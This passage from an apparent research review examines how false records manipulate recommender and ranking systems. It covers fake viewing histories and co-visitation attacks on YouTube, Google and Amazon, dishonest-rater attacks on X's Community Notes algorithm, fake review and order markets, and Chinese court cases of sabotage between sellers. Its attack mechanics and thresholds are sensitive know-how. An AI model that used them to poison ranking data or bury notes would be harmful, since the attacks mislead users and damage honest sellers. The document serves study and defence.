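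On YouTube, Xing and colleagues used false viewing histories to promote videos from 100 popular channels to newly created accounts. They then opened 114 other videos, and the suggestions included at least one promoted video every time. Their test on 22 volunteers with long viewing histories is more informative, because new accounts have no real history to offset the false one. Fourteen of the volunteers (64%) saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch.

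One of the YouTube tests did alter data that all users share. The researchers uploaded two videos of their own and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. YouTube linked the videos after fewer than 70 views of each, so a false view of the first led YouTube to suggest the second. The second video took the top place in 80 of 114 viewings.

Google personalised its results in two ways, using a person's last few searches and their long-term search history. The researchers attacked each separately, trying to raise web pages that already ranked between second and thirtieth for a shopping term. They counted an attack as a success if a page on the first screen of ten results rose at all, or if a page further down reached the first screen.

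| Starting position | False recent searches | False long-term history |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 10th | 371 of 846 pages rose (44%) | 851 of 4,959 pages rose (17%) |
| 11th to 30th | 358 of 1,290 reached the top ten (28%) | 80 of 11,020 reached the top ten (0.7%) |

The long-term figures overstate the attack's effectiveness because the researchers tried up to 25 random sets of search terms on each page and counted a success if any set produced a rise that survived 20 unrelated searches. False recent searches stopped having any effect after four further searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. The effect of a false long-term history lasted longer: of 100 pages that rose this way, 72 were still in their higher place after 60 more searches.

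On Amazon, the attack put a chosen bestseller on a new visitor's home page about 78% of the time. It was less successful with unpopular products, which had few links to other products through which Amazon could recommend them.

Xing and colleagues described their attacks as fragile. A site can block them by accepting only requests that carry a token it has issued, but it then loses information about what its users do on other sites. The same method can also be used for advertising fraud. In *Your online interests-Pwned!* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014), a website owner pollutes visitors' interest profiles so that advertisers pay more to reach them.

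### False links between items

An attack on lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed" reaches everyone who opens the page. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested one on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. A system of this kind counts how often the same person visits two items, and scores the pair as

similarity = wᵢⱼ / f(wᵢ, wⱼ)

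where wᵢⱼ is the number of joint visits, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to each item. In the version that YouTube had published, f multiplied the two totals. In Amazon's, it took the square root of that product.

YouTube's formula divides by a video's total views, which keeps popular videos from appearing beside everything but makes obscure ones easy to promote. Suppose that 100 of a video's 5,000 views came from people who also watched a certain kettle review. Its score beside that review is proportional to 100/5,000, or 0.02. A video with 500 views and no link to the review would overtake it after 11 fake visits to both it and the review, since 11/511 is about 0.0215. YouTube limited this advantage by leaving out videos with very few views.

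Huang and colleagues cited this 2017 work when they argued that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. On YouTube, demoting a video took more fake visits than promoting one, because the attacker had to promote several other videos to push the target off a list.

On each service, Yang and colleagues chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating hidden data, such as each item's visit count, and three weeks making fake visits from a single computer. On YouTube, with a limit of about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours, a promoted video appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts to alter individual recommendation lists succeeded, for both promotion and demotion.

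The other services gave attackers fewer opportunities. eBay hid its view counts and strongly favoured visits by registered users, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded there. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared beside more than 20 others, and some entries in Yelp's lists never moved, possibly because their owners had paid for the position. Amazon replaced its lists of viewed items with lists of purchased items once a product sold more than a few copies, so the researchers excluded those products from their results.

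All the services took 24 to 48 hours to react, which suggests that they recalculated their lists from accumulated data. This delay, and the fact that every visitor saw the new lists, make the experiment a test of training-data poisoning, unlike most of the work on personal histories. The promotion results are convincing because an unrelated video seldom appears beside 200 others by chance. The demotion results are weaker because the researchers counted a success whenever the target disappeared from a list, although items also drop out for ordinary reasons and the figures do not separate the two.

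Both experiments are old, and their success rates don't show how these services would respond today. Yang and colleagues noted that Google's researchers had described a new YouTube recommender based on deep learning, and did not know whether their attack would work on it. Huang and colleagues later attacked deep-learning recommenders, but on public film and music data. The Amazon search ranker that Dong and colleagues described in 2026 is also very different from a single ratio of visit counts. The weakness may well remain wherever a service still learns from joint visits by accounts it can't verify.

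### A single early vote

False records can also change a ranking by influencing the people who see them. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments one up-vote or one down-vote and compared them with comments they had left alone. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on a Reddit-like site that the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

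Unlike the attacks on YouTube and eBay, this study used random assignment. A comment with a high score may simply be good, but chance alone decided which comments received the extra vote, so any later difference between the groups must come from that vote or from luck. With so many comments, luck could account for only a small difference.

According to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a false up-vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised comments' final scores by 25%. False down-votes did not lower final scores on average, because some readers followed the false vote while others voted the comment back up to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out.

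This asymmetry suggests that false votes are less effective at demoting items than at promoting them, at least where readers can see an item and disagree with its score. It also suggests that an attacker could gain more by voting up a rival's competitors than by voting down the rival. However, an average effect of zero doesn't mean that every comment recovered, which matters when an attacker wants to demote one particular comment.

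The correction also depends on readers still coming across the item. In the proof by Golrezaei and colleagues described earlier, a product with a falsely poor record dropped out of sight, so no genuine customer corrected the record. Readers are much more likely to see a comment with one down-vote than a product on the tenth page of search results. The experiment measured how people respond to a displayed score, and a ranking model that learns from votes would add its own response to theirs.

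### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes the public sees. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the code and ratings that X publishes to find out how many dishonest raters it would take to keep good notes hidden.

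The algorithm is a form of the matrix factorisation described at the start. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts it as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the helpfulness of note n. The last two numbers place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which might run from left to right. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. X's basic rule is to show a note only if

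iₙ > 0.4 and |fₙ| < 0.5

Training penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large opinion values (0.15 against 0.03), so the fitted model attributes approval to shared opinion where possible. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

The table gives rough estimates of what this means for an attacker. In the simulated population, μ is 0.17 and the average leniency is 0.25, so an average rater starts from 0.42. The estimates are based on every rater having this average leniency and on opinions being 1 or −1. They leave out the penalties except where the model has to divide credit between helpfulness and opinion.

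| Ratings for the note | Average rating | Helpfulness iₙ | Opinion fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all "helpful" | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | Yes |
| One side only, all "helpful" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | No |
| Both sides, 10% "not helpful" | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |
| Both sides, 20% "not helpful" | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0 | No |

A note that every honest rater approves of scores only 0.18 above the threshold. If about a fifth of its raters falsely call it unhelpful, it stays hidden. It takes fewer false ratings to hide a note that some honest raters dislike. The real model can also estimate that a particular rater is harsh and discount their low ratings, but it will do little of this for a rater who is honest about most notes.

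The second safeguard discards all of a person's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the algorithm's decisions.

Truong and colleagues tested X's code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows which real notes are truly helpful or which raters are dishonest. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, about 60% of which were "helpful". The mix of ratings and the number per note and per rater followed the pattern in the data that X published on 27 June 2025.

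Even when every rater was honest and opinion was not polarised, the algorithm failed to show 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. Missing ratings seem to be the main cause. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, the share was 1.3%.

The researchers then made some raters dishonest. In one version, these raters marked down every note they thought helpful enough to be shown. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, the few notes that appeared were all unhelpful. The filter removed most dishonest raters while they were rare. Above 12%, they changed the algorithm's decisions so much that their ratings matched those decisions, so the filter let them through.

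In the other version, the dishonest raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way. This is closer to a political campaign and needed more raters. At about 5% of raters, the targeted notes began to do worse than the rest. At about 20%, the algorithm hid every helpful note in the targeted group and treated the other group much as before. The share of targeted notes that it showed fell from around 20% to around 1%. Most of the people the filter removed in this version were honest, even when it caught many dishonest raters.

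Honest raters' habits can make the attack easier. Truong and colleagues varied how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other. Depending on the combination, dishonest raters had to make up 5% to 19% of all raters to hide 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

The simulation scattered the dishonest raters over the notes at random, whereas an organised group could concentrate on a few. The average note on X has about 71 ratings, so such a group could be a large share of those notes' raters with far fewer accounts than the 58,000 or so that make up five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data, a number that seems out of reach for most attackers. The experiments don't test how well the filter would cope with such a group. They also leave out any checks that X makes on accounts before it counts their ratings.

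The simulated raters followed the same equation as the algorithm, with opinion on a single scale. This should favour the algorithm, since real people differ in more than one way. The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern because they depend on the assumed spread of leniency and opinion and on the June 2025 code. Changing the filter or the 0.4 threshold would alter them.

A sudden fall in the number of notes shown from one side could alert a platform to this kind of attack. But the platform can only notice the fall if it knows which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates of that became less accurate during the attack. Truong and colleagues recommend checking those estimates against an outside source.

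The results may matter beyond X because Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, though neither lets outsiders examine its code or data. In 2025, Meta had about 70,000 contributors and TikTok about 80,000. Of the studies described earlier, the most similar is Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's work on playlists, which also used a public version of a deployed model.

For sellers, Community Notes is the nearest available evidence on how a whole class of items can lose visibility. It doesn't test group demotion as defined here, where items in the group that attackers never interacted with fall too. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so dishonest raters probably rated most of the notes they wanted to hide, leaving few untouched.

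### Why researchers seldom test on live services

A promotion test can be nearly harmless if researchers promote something of their own, as Xing and colleagues did with their two videos, but a demotion test has to harm someone else. Yang and colleagues kept their attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that their work was exempt from ethics board review. They argued that no known method could produce their results without some effect on real systems. Their discussion of risk covers the companies and their users, but not the owners of the items they demoted, who on eBay were people trying to make a living, or the people they demoted on LinkedIn.

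Researchers could avoid this by creating the victim listing too, but a new listing has no established record for an attack to overcome. They would therefore learn little about attacks on popular rivals, which a real attacker is likely to target.

Platform rules and costs also limit live tests. Fake orders would break policies such as Lazada's, whoever places them. They also cost money, which is why Yang and colleagues tested lists based on views rather than purchases. The live evidence is therefore mostly about clicks and views, which are the cheapest records to fake and probably the ones marketplaces trust least.

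A successful live test proves that the service accepted the false records and that its output changed, but not which part of the system changed. A counter of recent visits, a stored list and a retrained model can all produce the same change on the screen, but the effects of false records last much longer in some than in others. In the Google tests, for example, one kind of false history wore off within ten minutes, while the other usually lasted more than 60 searches. Yang and colleagues recorded their results while the fake visits were continuing, so their figures don't show how long the altered lists would have lasted afterwards.

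To measure a lasting effect on a trained model, researchers would have to add false records to randomly chosen items, stop adding them, and track the ranks of both the attacked and the untouched items past a known retraining date. They would then delete the false records, retrain the model and check whether the ranks recovered. Outsiders can do this with published code because they control the training, but not with a live service, because they can only guess when it retrains. A platform could run the test without harming any seller by retraining a private copy of its ranker on a copy of its data and never showing the results to customers.

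## Market data on the scale and targets of manipulation

Outside researchers don't know which reviews and orders in real marketplaces are fake, because the people who fake them try to make them look genuine. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, all of which have weaknesses.

| Method | What stands in for the truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two review sites | Reviews on the site that accepts only paying customers | The sites may attract different people |
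| Study the reviews a platform has filtered out | The platform's own judgement | The filter can miss fakes and flag genuine reviews |
| Watch sellers recruit reviewers or buyers | The seller's own request | Sellers who recruit elsewhere stay hidden |
| Train a classifier on known cases | The known cases | Other sellers and other years may differ |
| Run a shopping experiment | Fake reviews that the researchers wrote | Participants don't spend their own money |

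Market data strongly support the claim that false records exist. They contain much less evidence on whether those records change an item's rank, and almost none on whether they change what a trained model has learned about a group of sellers. Public debate often fails to distinguish these three claims.

### Hotels with a rival next door

TripAdvisor let anyone review a hotel, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a record of the card payment. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews collected from both sites in October 2011 for 2,931 hotels in US cities.

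TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, giving an average hotel 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia, so a simple comparison would have proved little. The researchers asked instead whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels with a rival within half a kilometre:

effect of a neighbour = (L on TripAdvisor − L on Expedia, hotels with a neighbour) − (L on TripAdvisor − L on Expedia, hotels without one)

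L is the share of reviews with one or two stars. If hotels with neighbours are worse, reviews on both sites should show it, and the difference in quality cancels out. The calculation also adjusts for each hotel's age, class, type of location and city.

Having a neighbouring hotel raised a hotel's share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of 25%. If the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, the share was 4.7 points higher than for an isolated hotel, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with 120 in all. The effect was 2.5 points smaller when the neighbour's owner had several hotels. Mayzlin and colleagues attribute this to the risk of getting caught, because a fake review helps one hotel but the penalty can fall on every hotel the owner has. TripAdvisor once removed reviews from several hotels in an Irish group after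 an executive at one of them had solicited praise.

Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners. This is weaker evidence of fraud, because TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. It's harder to explain innocently why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, which guests rarely know. The method can't identify who wrote any particular review. It also can't give the total number of fake reviews, because it would miss any that were spread evenly across all hotels.

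### Yelp's filter as evidence

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) measures fraud by proxy, using the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious. The filter marked roughly 16% of reviews, but the share that were fake could be higher or lower. For example, it would be 12% if a quarter of the filtered reviews were genuine and the filter missed no fakes, or 32% if every filtered review was fake and the filter caught only half of the fakes.

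Suspicious restaurant reviews follow a pattern similar to that of hotel reviews. Alabama Public Radio (2013), reporting on an earlier version of the study, said that restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake positive reviews of themselves, and that chains were less likely to cheat. Restaurants with more local competition might also leave negative reviews for their rivals.

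A filter doesn't identify who wrote a review, however, so the role of competitors is inferred from where the suspicious reviews occur. The filter itself could also produce part of the pattern. If it is more likely to flag reviews by people who have written few, and such people often review little-known restaurants, those restaurants will look more fraudulent than they are.

### Sellers who recruit reviewers

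He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers buy reviews. Their data cover about 1,500 products from 26 groups, along with 2,714 competing products, between October 2019 and November 2020, according to Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a report for the UK's Department for Business and Trade.

A seller's request for paid reviews is much better evidence of manipulation than suspicious wording in a review. But it identifies only the product, not which of its reviews are fake, since some may come from genuine buyers. Products whose sellers had bought reviews accounted for 34% of the reviews in the data, and Amazon removed 9% of those reviews during the period.

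The trade in paid reviews continues. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google, often through Facebook. It also describes specialised websites that arrange such reviews using individuals or bots. A Global News story about the report, *True or false?*, mentions social media posts offering 100 reviews for $180, or $1.80 each.

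Some fake reviews have no obvious motive. The owner of a Halifax café told Global News about a five-star review that mentioned a mushroom quesadilla, which the café doesn't serve. She didn't know who had written it or why. Paid reviewers may rate unrelated businesses to look like ordinary customers, just as fake accounts in simulated attacks use filler ratings.

### Where the estimate of 11 to 15% comes from

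The most widely quoted figure on fake reviews is that they make up 11 to 15% of the total in some product categories. Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews* rounds it to one in seven, and Global News repeated the range in 2026. It comes from Alma Economics, whose researchers reached it in four steps:

1. They linked two products whenever at least one person had reviewed both. Paid reviewers are a fairly small pool of people who each review many products, so products that buy reviews should be unusually closely linked.
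2. They measured each product's place in this network. One measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of possible links among a product's neighbours that exist. Four neighbours make six pairs, so three links among them give a value of 0.5.
3. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on the data from the Facebook groups. It used the network measures and details such as the number and timing of reviews.
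4. They applied the model to about 1.8 million Amazon reviews and about 235,000 from eight other shops popular in the UK.

On Amazon, the model classed 11.1% of reviews of home and kitchen goods as fake, 11.5% for sports and outdoor goods and 12.9% for electronics. For the other eight shops, its estimates ranged from 32.5% to 46.1%. The 15% figure is the average for all nine shops, weighted by the number of reviews, so Amazon dominates it. The two ends of the range therefore describe different sets of shops, and the range is not a margin of error. Alma Economics treats the estimates for the other eight shops with much more caution, because its samples from them were too thin to build a reliable network. Its summary, *The impact of online fake reviews* (2023), gives the range as 11 to 14%.

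The Amazon reviews date from May 1996 to October 2018, so a figure that people still cite in 2026 covers a period before modern language models could write convincing reviews, as they do in the RAGAN attack described earlier.

The training labels also appear to count every review of a product as fake if its seller had bought reviews. If so, the estimate includes genuine reviews of those products, which inflates it. Training the model only on sellers who recruited in the Facebook groups could also lower it, since the model may miss fake reviews bought elsewhere.

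On a fifth of the training data, held back for testing, the random forest was right more than 99.9% of the time, while two simpler models were right 75% to 83% of the time. The random forest's score may overstate its accuracy on products it has never seen. The inputs describe products, so all reviews of one product have much the same values. If a product's reviews were split between the training and test sets, the model could have classified the test reviews correctly by recognising the product.

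### Fake orders for sale

Orders are harder to fake than reviews because somebody has to make a purchase. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues joined five websites that organised fake orders for sellers on Taobao, and recorded their activity for two months in early 2014. They found 219,165 requests from 11,130 sellers, for goods worth about $3.45 million. These sellers were brushing, as described earlier, and usually didn't send even an empty parcel.

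The sites' average commissions ranged from $0.28 to $0.38 per order, and a parcel tracking number cost another $0.40 to $0.70. The seller got back the price of the goods, so a fake order for physical goods cost roughly $0.70 to $1.10, while the average order had a face value of about $16.

The researchers identified 4,109 shops involved by accepting tasks, noting each shop's name and then withdrawing. Taobao had shut down 89 of these shops or reset their reputation scores to zero, a detection rate of 2.2%.

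That rate is the share of sellers caught in a short period rather than the share of fake orders detected. It also leaves out milder penalties, such as the lower search rank that Taobao imposed in the sabotage case mentioned at the start. But the researchers could identify only shops whose tasks were open to their accounts, so they probably missed the most cautious sellers, who may have been even less likely to be caught.

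### What fake reviews do to buyers

Alma Economics also tested how fake reviews influence people. It asked 4,818 UK adults to choose one of three similar products, such as kettles, in a realistic online shop. All three had the same price and a rating of 4.5 stars. For some participants, five of the 25 reviews of one product were fake praise.

Well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% (apparently percentage points) more likely to choose the product, and 9.2% more likely if it cost more than £80. Clumsy fakes made people 5.3% less likely to choose it. In principle, a seller could therefore harm a rival by praising its product unconvincingly, much as reverse brushing harms a rival with orders that appear to help it. The experiment didn't test whether anyone does this.

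In a similar experiment, Akesson, Hahn and Metcalfe found that fake reviews steered people towards lower-quality products, and estimated the loss at about $0.12 per dollar spent. According to Alma Economics, participants in that experiment were 12.6 percentage points more likely to choose a low-quality product when they saw both fake reviews and inflated star ratings. Alma Economics kept star ratings equal in its own experiment, so it did not measure what may be the larger part of the effect.

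Its estimate of the annual harm to UK consumers is correspondingly uncertain, ranging from £50 million to £312 million. The low figure is based on 10% of reviews being fake and the high figure on 42%. The two figures are also based on different losses per misled buyer.

Osborne notes that fake reviews harm honest sellers, who must compete with inflated ratings and may feel driven to buy reviews themselves. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 with new measurements of how fake reviews affect sales or rank, so the figures for these effects come from older work.

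### Which sellers lose most

The hotel data are the most direct evidence on who receives false negative reviews, and they don't show that small or independent businesses are targeted more than others. Whether a hotel had a neighbour, and who owned that neighbour, predicted extra bad reviews, but the hotel's own ownership had no clear effect. Independent hotels had 1.4 points more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than chain hotels after the same adjustments. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, though the true difference could also be as large as about 3.5 points.

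Small and independent sellers appear more often among those who cheat, as was the case with hotels and restaurants. On Taobao, half of the shops identified as buying fake orders were no more than 18 months old, and a quarter were under six months old. Honest new shops are likely to suffer because they compete with new shops that have bought a sales record.

A false review also does more damage to a seller with few genuine ones, as in the kettle example. Lappas and colleagues assessed hotels' vulnerability in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility* (2016), which Jin and colleagues cite in their work on brushing. Such assessments start from observed reviews and model how an attack would change them.

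The table uses averages from the hotel study to estimate roughly how an attack could change a hotel's rating. It starts with the observed average TripAdvisor rating of 3.52 and adds a hypothetical attack of six one-star reviews, close to the number of extra bad reviews that Mayzlin and colleagues estimated.

| Genuine reviews | Rating before | Rating after six one-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.52 | 2.94 |
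| 120 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.52 | 3.50 |

Each of the three hotels would need 11 extra five-star reviews to get back to 3.52. A busy hotel might collect those in weeks, while a new one might need a year and would attract fewer guests to write them in the meantime.

A known brand may also offer some protection. Alabama Public Radio reported that chain restaurants benefit little from Yelp, presumably because diners already know what to expect. If so, a false review should hurt a chain less than an unknown restaurant. The evidence that small, new and unbranded sellers are more vulnerable is therefore mostly indirect, and there is little sign that attackers single them out.

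There are also anecdotes about deliberate attacks. Kay Dean, a former US federal prosecutor who investigates fake reviews, told Global News that she had found marketing companies with networks of profiles that post negative reviews. She didn't give a figure for how common this is.

### Whether the rank changes

None of these studies recorded a seller's position in search results before and after an attack. Mayzlin and colleagues measured shares of reviews, while Alma Economics measured choices among three products in random order, which rules out any effect of position.

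Xu and colleagues say that search engines on online marketplaces usually list sellers with higher reputations first. They compared the reputation scores of clothing shops that bought fake orders with those of ordinary clothing shops of similar age. Over four weeks, the median shop that bought orders gained 22 to 30 points, depending on its age, while the median ordinary shop gained none. Because Taobao awarded a point for each completed sale with a good rating, the fake orders alone could account for the whole difference.

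Better evidence on whether a false reputation attracts customers comes from 12 shops that Xu and colleagues followed. The shops bought reputation points in bulk from a service that charged $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001. Each shop got its points within a day. Their scores then stayed flat for the next 10 to 15 days, and Taobao reset two of them to zero. Ratings from new customers should have added points, so the flat scores suggest that the purchases did not quickly bring in many genuine customers. Twelve shops are too few to be sure, and a higher rank may take longer to produce sales.

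Fake reviews can also affect a ranker indirectly, through the real purchases of people they mislead. Suppose that 1,000 shoppers choose among three equally good products and would normally buy about 333 of each. If one product had well-written fake reviews, it would sell about 364 and the others about 318 each, based on the effect Alma Economics measured. A ranker that counts sales would place it first. If the platform later deleted the fake reviews, the 31 extra sales would stay in the training data because they were real purchases.

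Evidence about groups would require data on sellers who had no part in the manipulation. An outage during the Taobao study shows how researchers might get it. One of the five websites was offline from 21 February to 6 March 2014. Few of the sellers who used it are likely to have had an account on another site, because only 52 of the sellers Xu and colleagues identified used more than one. Researchers who had tracked search results could have compared the ranks of these sellers with those of similar shops that bought no manipulation, before, during and after the outage.

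The result might have been a promotion rather than a demotion. Most manipulation in these markets is promotion, much of it by new shops. A ranker with a shared feature for new shops, like the one in the earlier illustration, could learn from their fake orders that new shops sell well, and would then rank honest new shops too high. The honest shops' ranks would fall once the fake orders stopped and the platform retrained the ranker. But a change to a fixed Taobao rule for new shops at about the same time could cause the same fall.

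## Court files and incident reports of sabotage between sellers

Market data can suggest that someone is faking reviews or orders, but only an investigation can establish who is doing it and why. A limited search found such cases mostly in China, and most of the details come from press reports and short official summaries rather than full judgments.

### Fake orders for a rival in Nanjing

The reverse brushing case mentioned at the start, with 1,500 fake orders, involved two Taobao shops that checked academic work for plagiarism. Dong, who ran one of them, hired a university student to place the orders with his main competitor, Paper Pass. According to Sixth Tone, Dong knew that Taobao treats a surge in sales as a possible sign of fraud, and he hoped the platform would punish Paper Pass for faking sales.

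Taobao lowered Paper Pass's search rank. The penalty usually lasts a month, but Taobao cut it to five days after Paper Pass contested it. According to court documents, the shop lost nearly 160,000 yuan, or about $23,000. If it lost all of that during the five days, the penalty cost it about 32,000 yuan a day, and a full month at that rate would have cost almost a million yuan.

An investigation traced the orders to Dong and the student. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court found both guilty and concluded that Dong had acted out of revenge. Sixth Tone reported that he would spend a year in jail. The presiding judge called it China's first sentence for the crime of sabotaging production, probably meaning the first for conduct of this kind. A second article, Sixth Tone's *In Judicial First, Man Imprisoned for Fake Taobao Reviews*, also gives the loss as 159,000 yuan. Both are press accounts,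 so the sentence and the legal reasoning are less certain than if they came from the judgment itself.

The orders harmed Paper Pass only because Taobao had a rule against fake sales. A ranker trained on sales would have counted the 1,500 extra orders as popularity and moved the shop up. *淘宝规则* (2015), the platform's general rules from shortly after the attack, states that Taobao decides violations on the facts it has established and then applies the rules strictly. Under such a system, an attacker who can create misleading facts can bring about the penalty.

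### Refunds and bad reviews in Zhejiang

Attackers used fake orders and bad reviews against an umbrella seller in Zhejiang province. *差评潮背后的『谜底』* (2024), an article in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the seller the pseudonym Song. In April 2023, Song's best-selling umbrella sold more than 300 units in a few hours. The next day many of the buyers asked for refunds, and dozens of bad reviews followed. There were two more attacks over the next two months, and in these the buyers usually asked for refunds only after Song had dispatched the goods.

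In all, buyers got refunds on more than 1,600 orders after dispatch and left over 100 bad reviews. The umbrella fell from first to second in its category on the shopping platform. Song's turnover dropped by a million yuan in the month after the bad reviews, and he lost between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan in profit. Orders that buyers did not send back cost him another 13,000 yuan in delivery fees. To regain first place, he cut his price and tried to attract good reviews from genuine buyers.

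Police followed the payments to an e-commerce company in Wenzhou with over a thousand employees. Many of its staff had left because of low pay, and some had helped other shops overtake its products. One had joined Song and turned his umbrella into a bestseller. The company's owner and its second-in-command, Chen, allegedly decided to attack every category leader that a former employee worked for. A department that had rewarded customers for good reviews switched to organising bad ones, and the company hired outsiders at about 8 yuan an order.

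At that price, 1,600 orders would have cost about 12,800 yuan, a small fraction of Song's lost profit. Police believe the group placed more than 10,000 bad-review orders with over 100 merchants. By March 2024 they had detained or otherwise restricted 17 suspects, including Chen, on suspicion of sabotaging production. No court had yet reached a verdict, so the account of the company's motives comes from the police.

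The case is the most plausible example of false records misleading a ranking model, but it doesn't prove that the records had this effect. A platform operator quoted by 环球网, a Chinese news site, says that the main shopping platforms distribute traffic largely according to sales and the share of good reviews. The attack worsened Song's review record, and the refunds may have cancelled the sales. But shoppers who read the bad reviews may have bought other umbrellas, which would have lowered his sales and rank even if the platform had not used reviews in its ranking. A drop of one place probably can't account for a million yuan in lost turnover, so the reviews likely put off many customers directly.

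### False complaints

A seller can also get a rival's goods removed without false orders or ratings, by telling the platform that the goods are counterfeit or infringe a patent or trademark. China Daily's *Xu Xianben v. Tong Jiangang and YuhuanJinxin Plastics Co., Ltd* (2019) describes a case that began in March 2016, when Tong complained to Taobao that a pressure cooker in Xu's shop infringed his rights. Taobao deleted the product, and Xu lost the chance to sell it. The court held that a malicious complaint of this kind is unfair competition.

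The owner of a Taobao shop used forged authorisation papers and trademark certificates to complain about a rival shop that sold the same sportswear brand. The rival shop lost traffic and its reputation suffered. Rouse's *杭州首起电商恶意投诉案宣判* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded the rival shop 2.1 million yuan in January 2019, more than 13 times the reported loss in the Nanjing case.

Others have used complaints to extort money. The Drum's *Chinese court sentences two brothers to prison for extorting Taobao vendors* (2017) describes two brothers who filed complaints against sellers and offered to withdraw them for a "license fee". Alibaba discovered the scheme by analysing its data and reported it to the authorities in August 2016. The brothers had extorted between 1,000 and 30,000 yuan from 98 sellers in two months. The court convicted them of seven cases of extortion and sentenced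 one to 18 months in prison and the other to eight.

In all three cases the platform's complaints process was the point of failure, and a single complaint could be enough to remove a product.

### An unproven complaint on Amazon UK

The most recent account comes from an anonymous seller on Amazon's British site and has not been tested in court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*, describes the seller's post on Amazon's support forum. The seller blames a competitor whose prices he had undercut. He says a few accounts placed orders, demanded refunds and left one-star feedback, then began claiming his goods were counterfeit. He sent Amazon his invoices, and Amazon restored the listing a few days later.

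The seller said the same accounts then placed more orders. The buyers cancelled them within hours but were still able to leave one-star feedback, some of it calling him a scammer. Three days after restoring the product, Amazon suspended his whole account, again because of the counterfeit claims. He sent the invoices a second time. Amazon cleared the product but kept the account suspended and told him to wait 72 hours. He wrote the post about 48 hours into that wait.

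He gave no figure for his losses. As evidence that the buyers worked together, he cites the same accounts ordering goods for several addresses. He believes the competitor was passing the goods on to its own customers, which would have covered part of the cost of the attack. He says he sent Amazon's UK managers a large file of evidence about five days before his post and had received no reply.

An Amazon forum moderator replied that the concerns were serious but that they had "almost zero ability to assist with buyer related situations", and asked for the case number of any earlier report of buyer abuse. The moderator also pointed out that invoices may prove a product is authentic, but some brands also require sellers to have written permission. The suspension might therefore have had a legitimate cause, whatever the buyers were doing.

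Rijo also cites a LinkedIn post by the head of a firm that manages Amazon accounts, who describes attacks of this type as repeatable and says that certain keywords in a complaint trigger them without Amazon noticing. The post fits the seller's story but does not confirm it, since the two describe somewhat different methods. If the seller is right, the false claims misled Amazon in its process for suspending accounts. Neither the post nor the seller's story contains evidence that a ranking model learned from the orders or the feedback.

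### Bribed employees

In the United States, a 2020 indictment alleged that Rosenberg and others had bribed Amazon employees and contractors to restore suspended sellers and products and to act against rivals. Because the case concerned access to Amazon's internal systems, it belongs with the insider abuses set apart at the start.

### Clicks, likes and orders for hire

Courts and police have also dealt with the businesses that supply false records, mostly to customers who want to promote themselves. In a Chongqing case that China Intellectual Property Magazine summarises, a company called Shutui and its owner ran six websites between December 2017 and July 2019. The websites took orders for false clicks, views and reads on services owned by Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Shutui passed the orders to others to carry out and kept the difference in price.

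The Chongqing Fifth Intermediate People's Court held that this was unfair competition and ordered Shutui and its owner to pay two Tencent companies 1.2 million yuan. The payment covered Tencent's losses and expenses, so it doesn't measure what honest creators or sellers lost. The court considered honesty in business and harm to competitors, users and consumers, but didn't require proof that the false clicks had changed anyone's rank.

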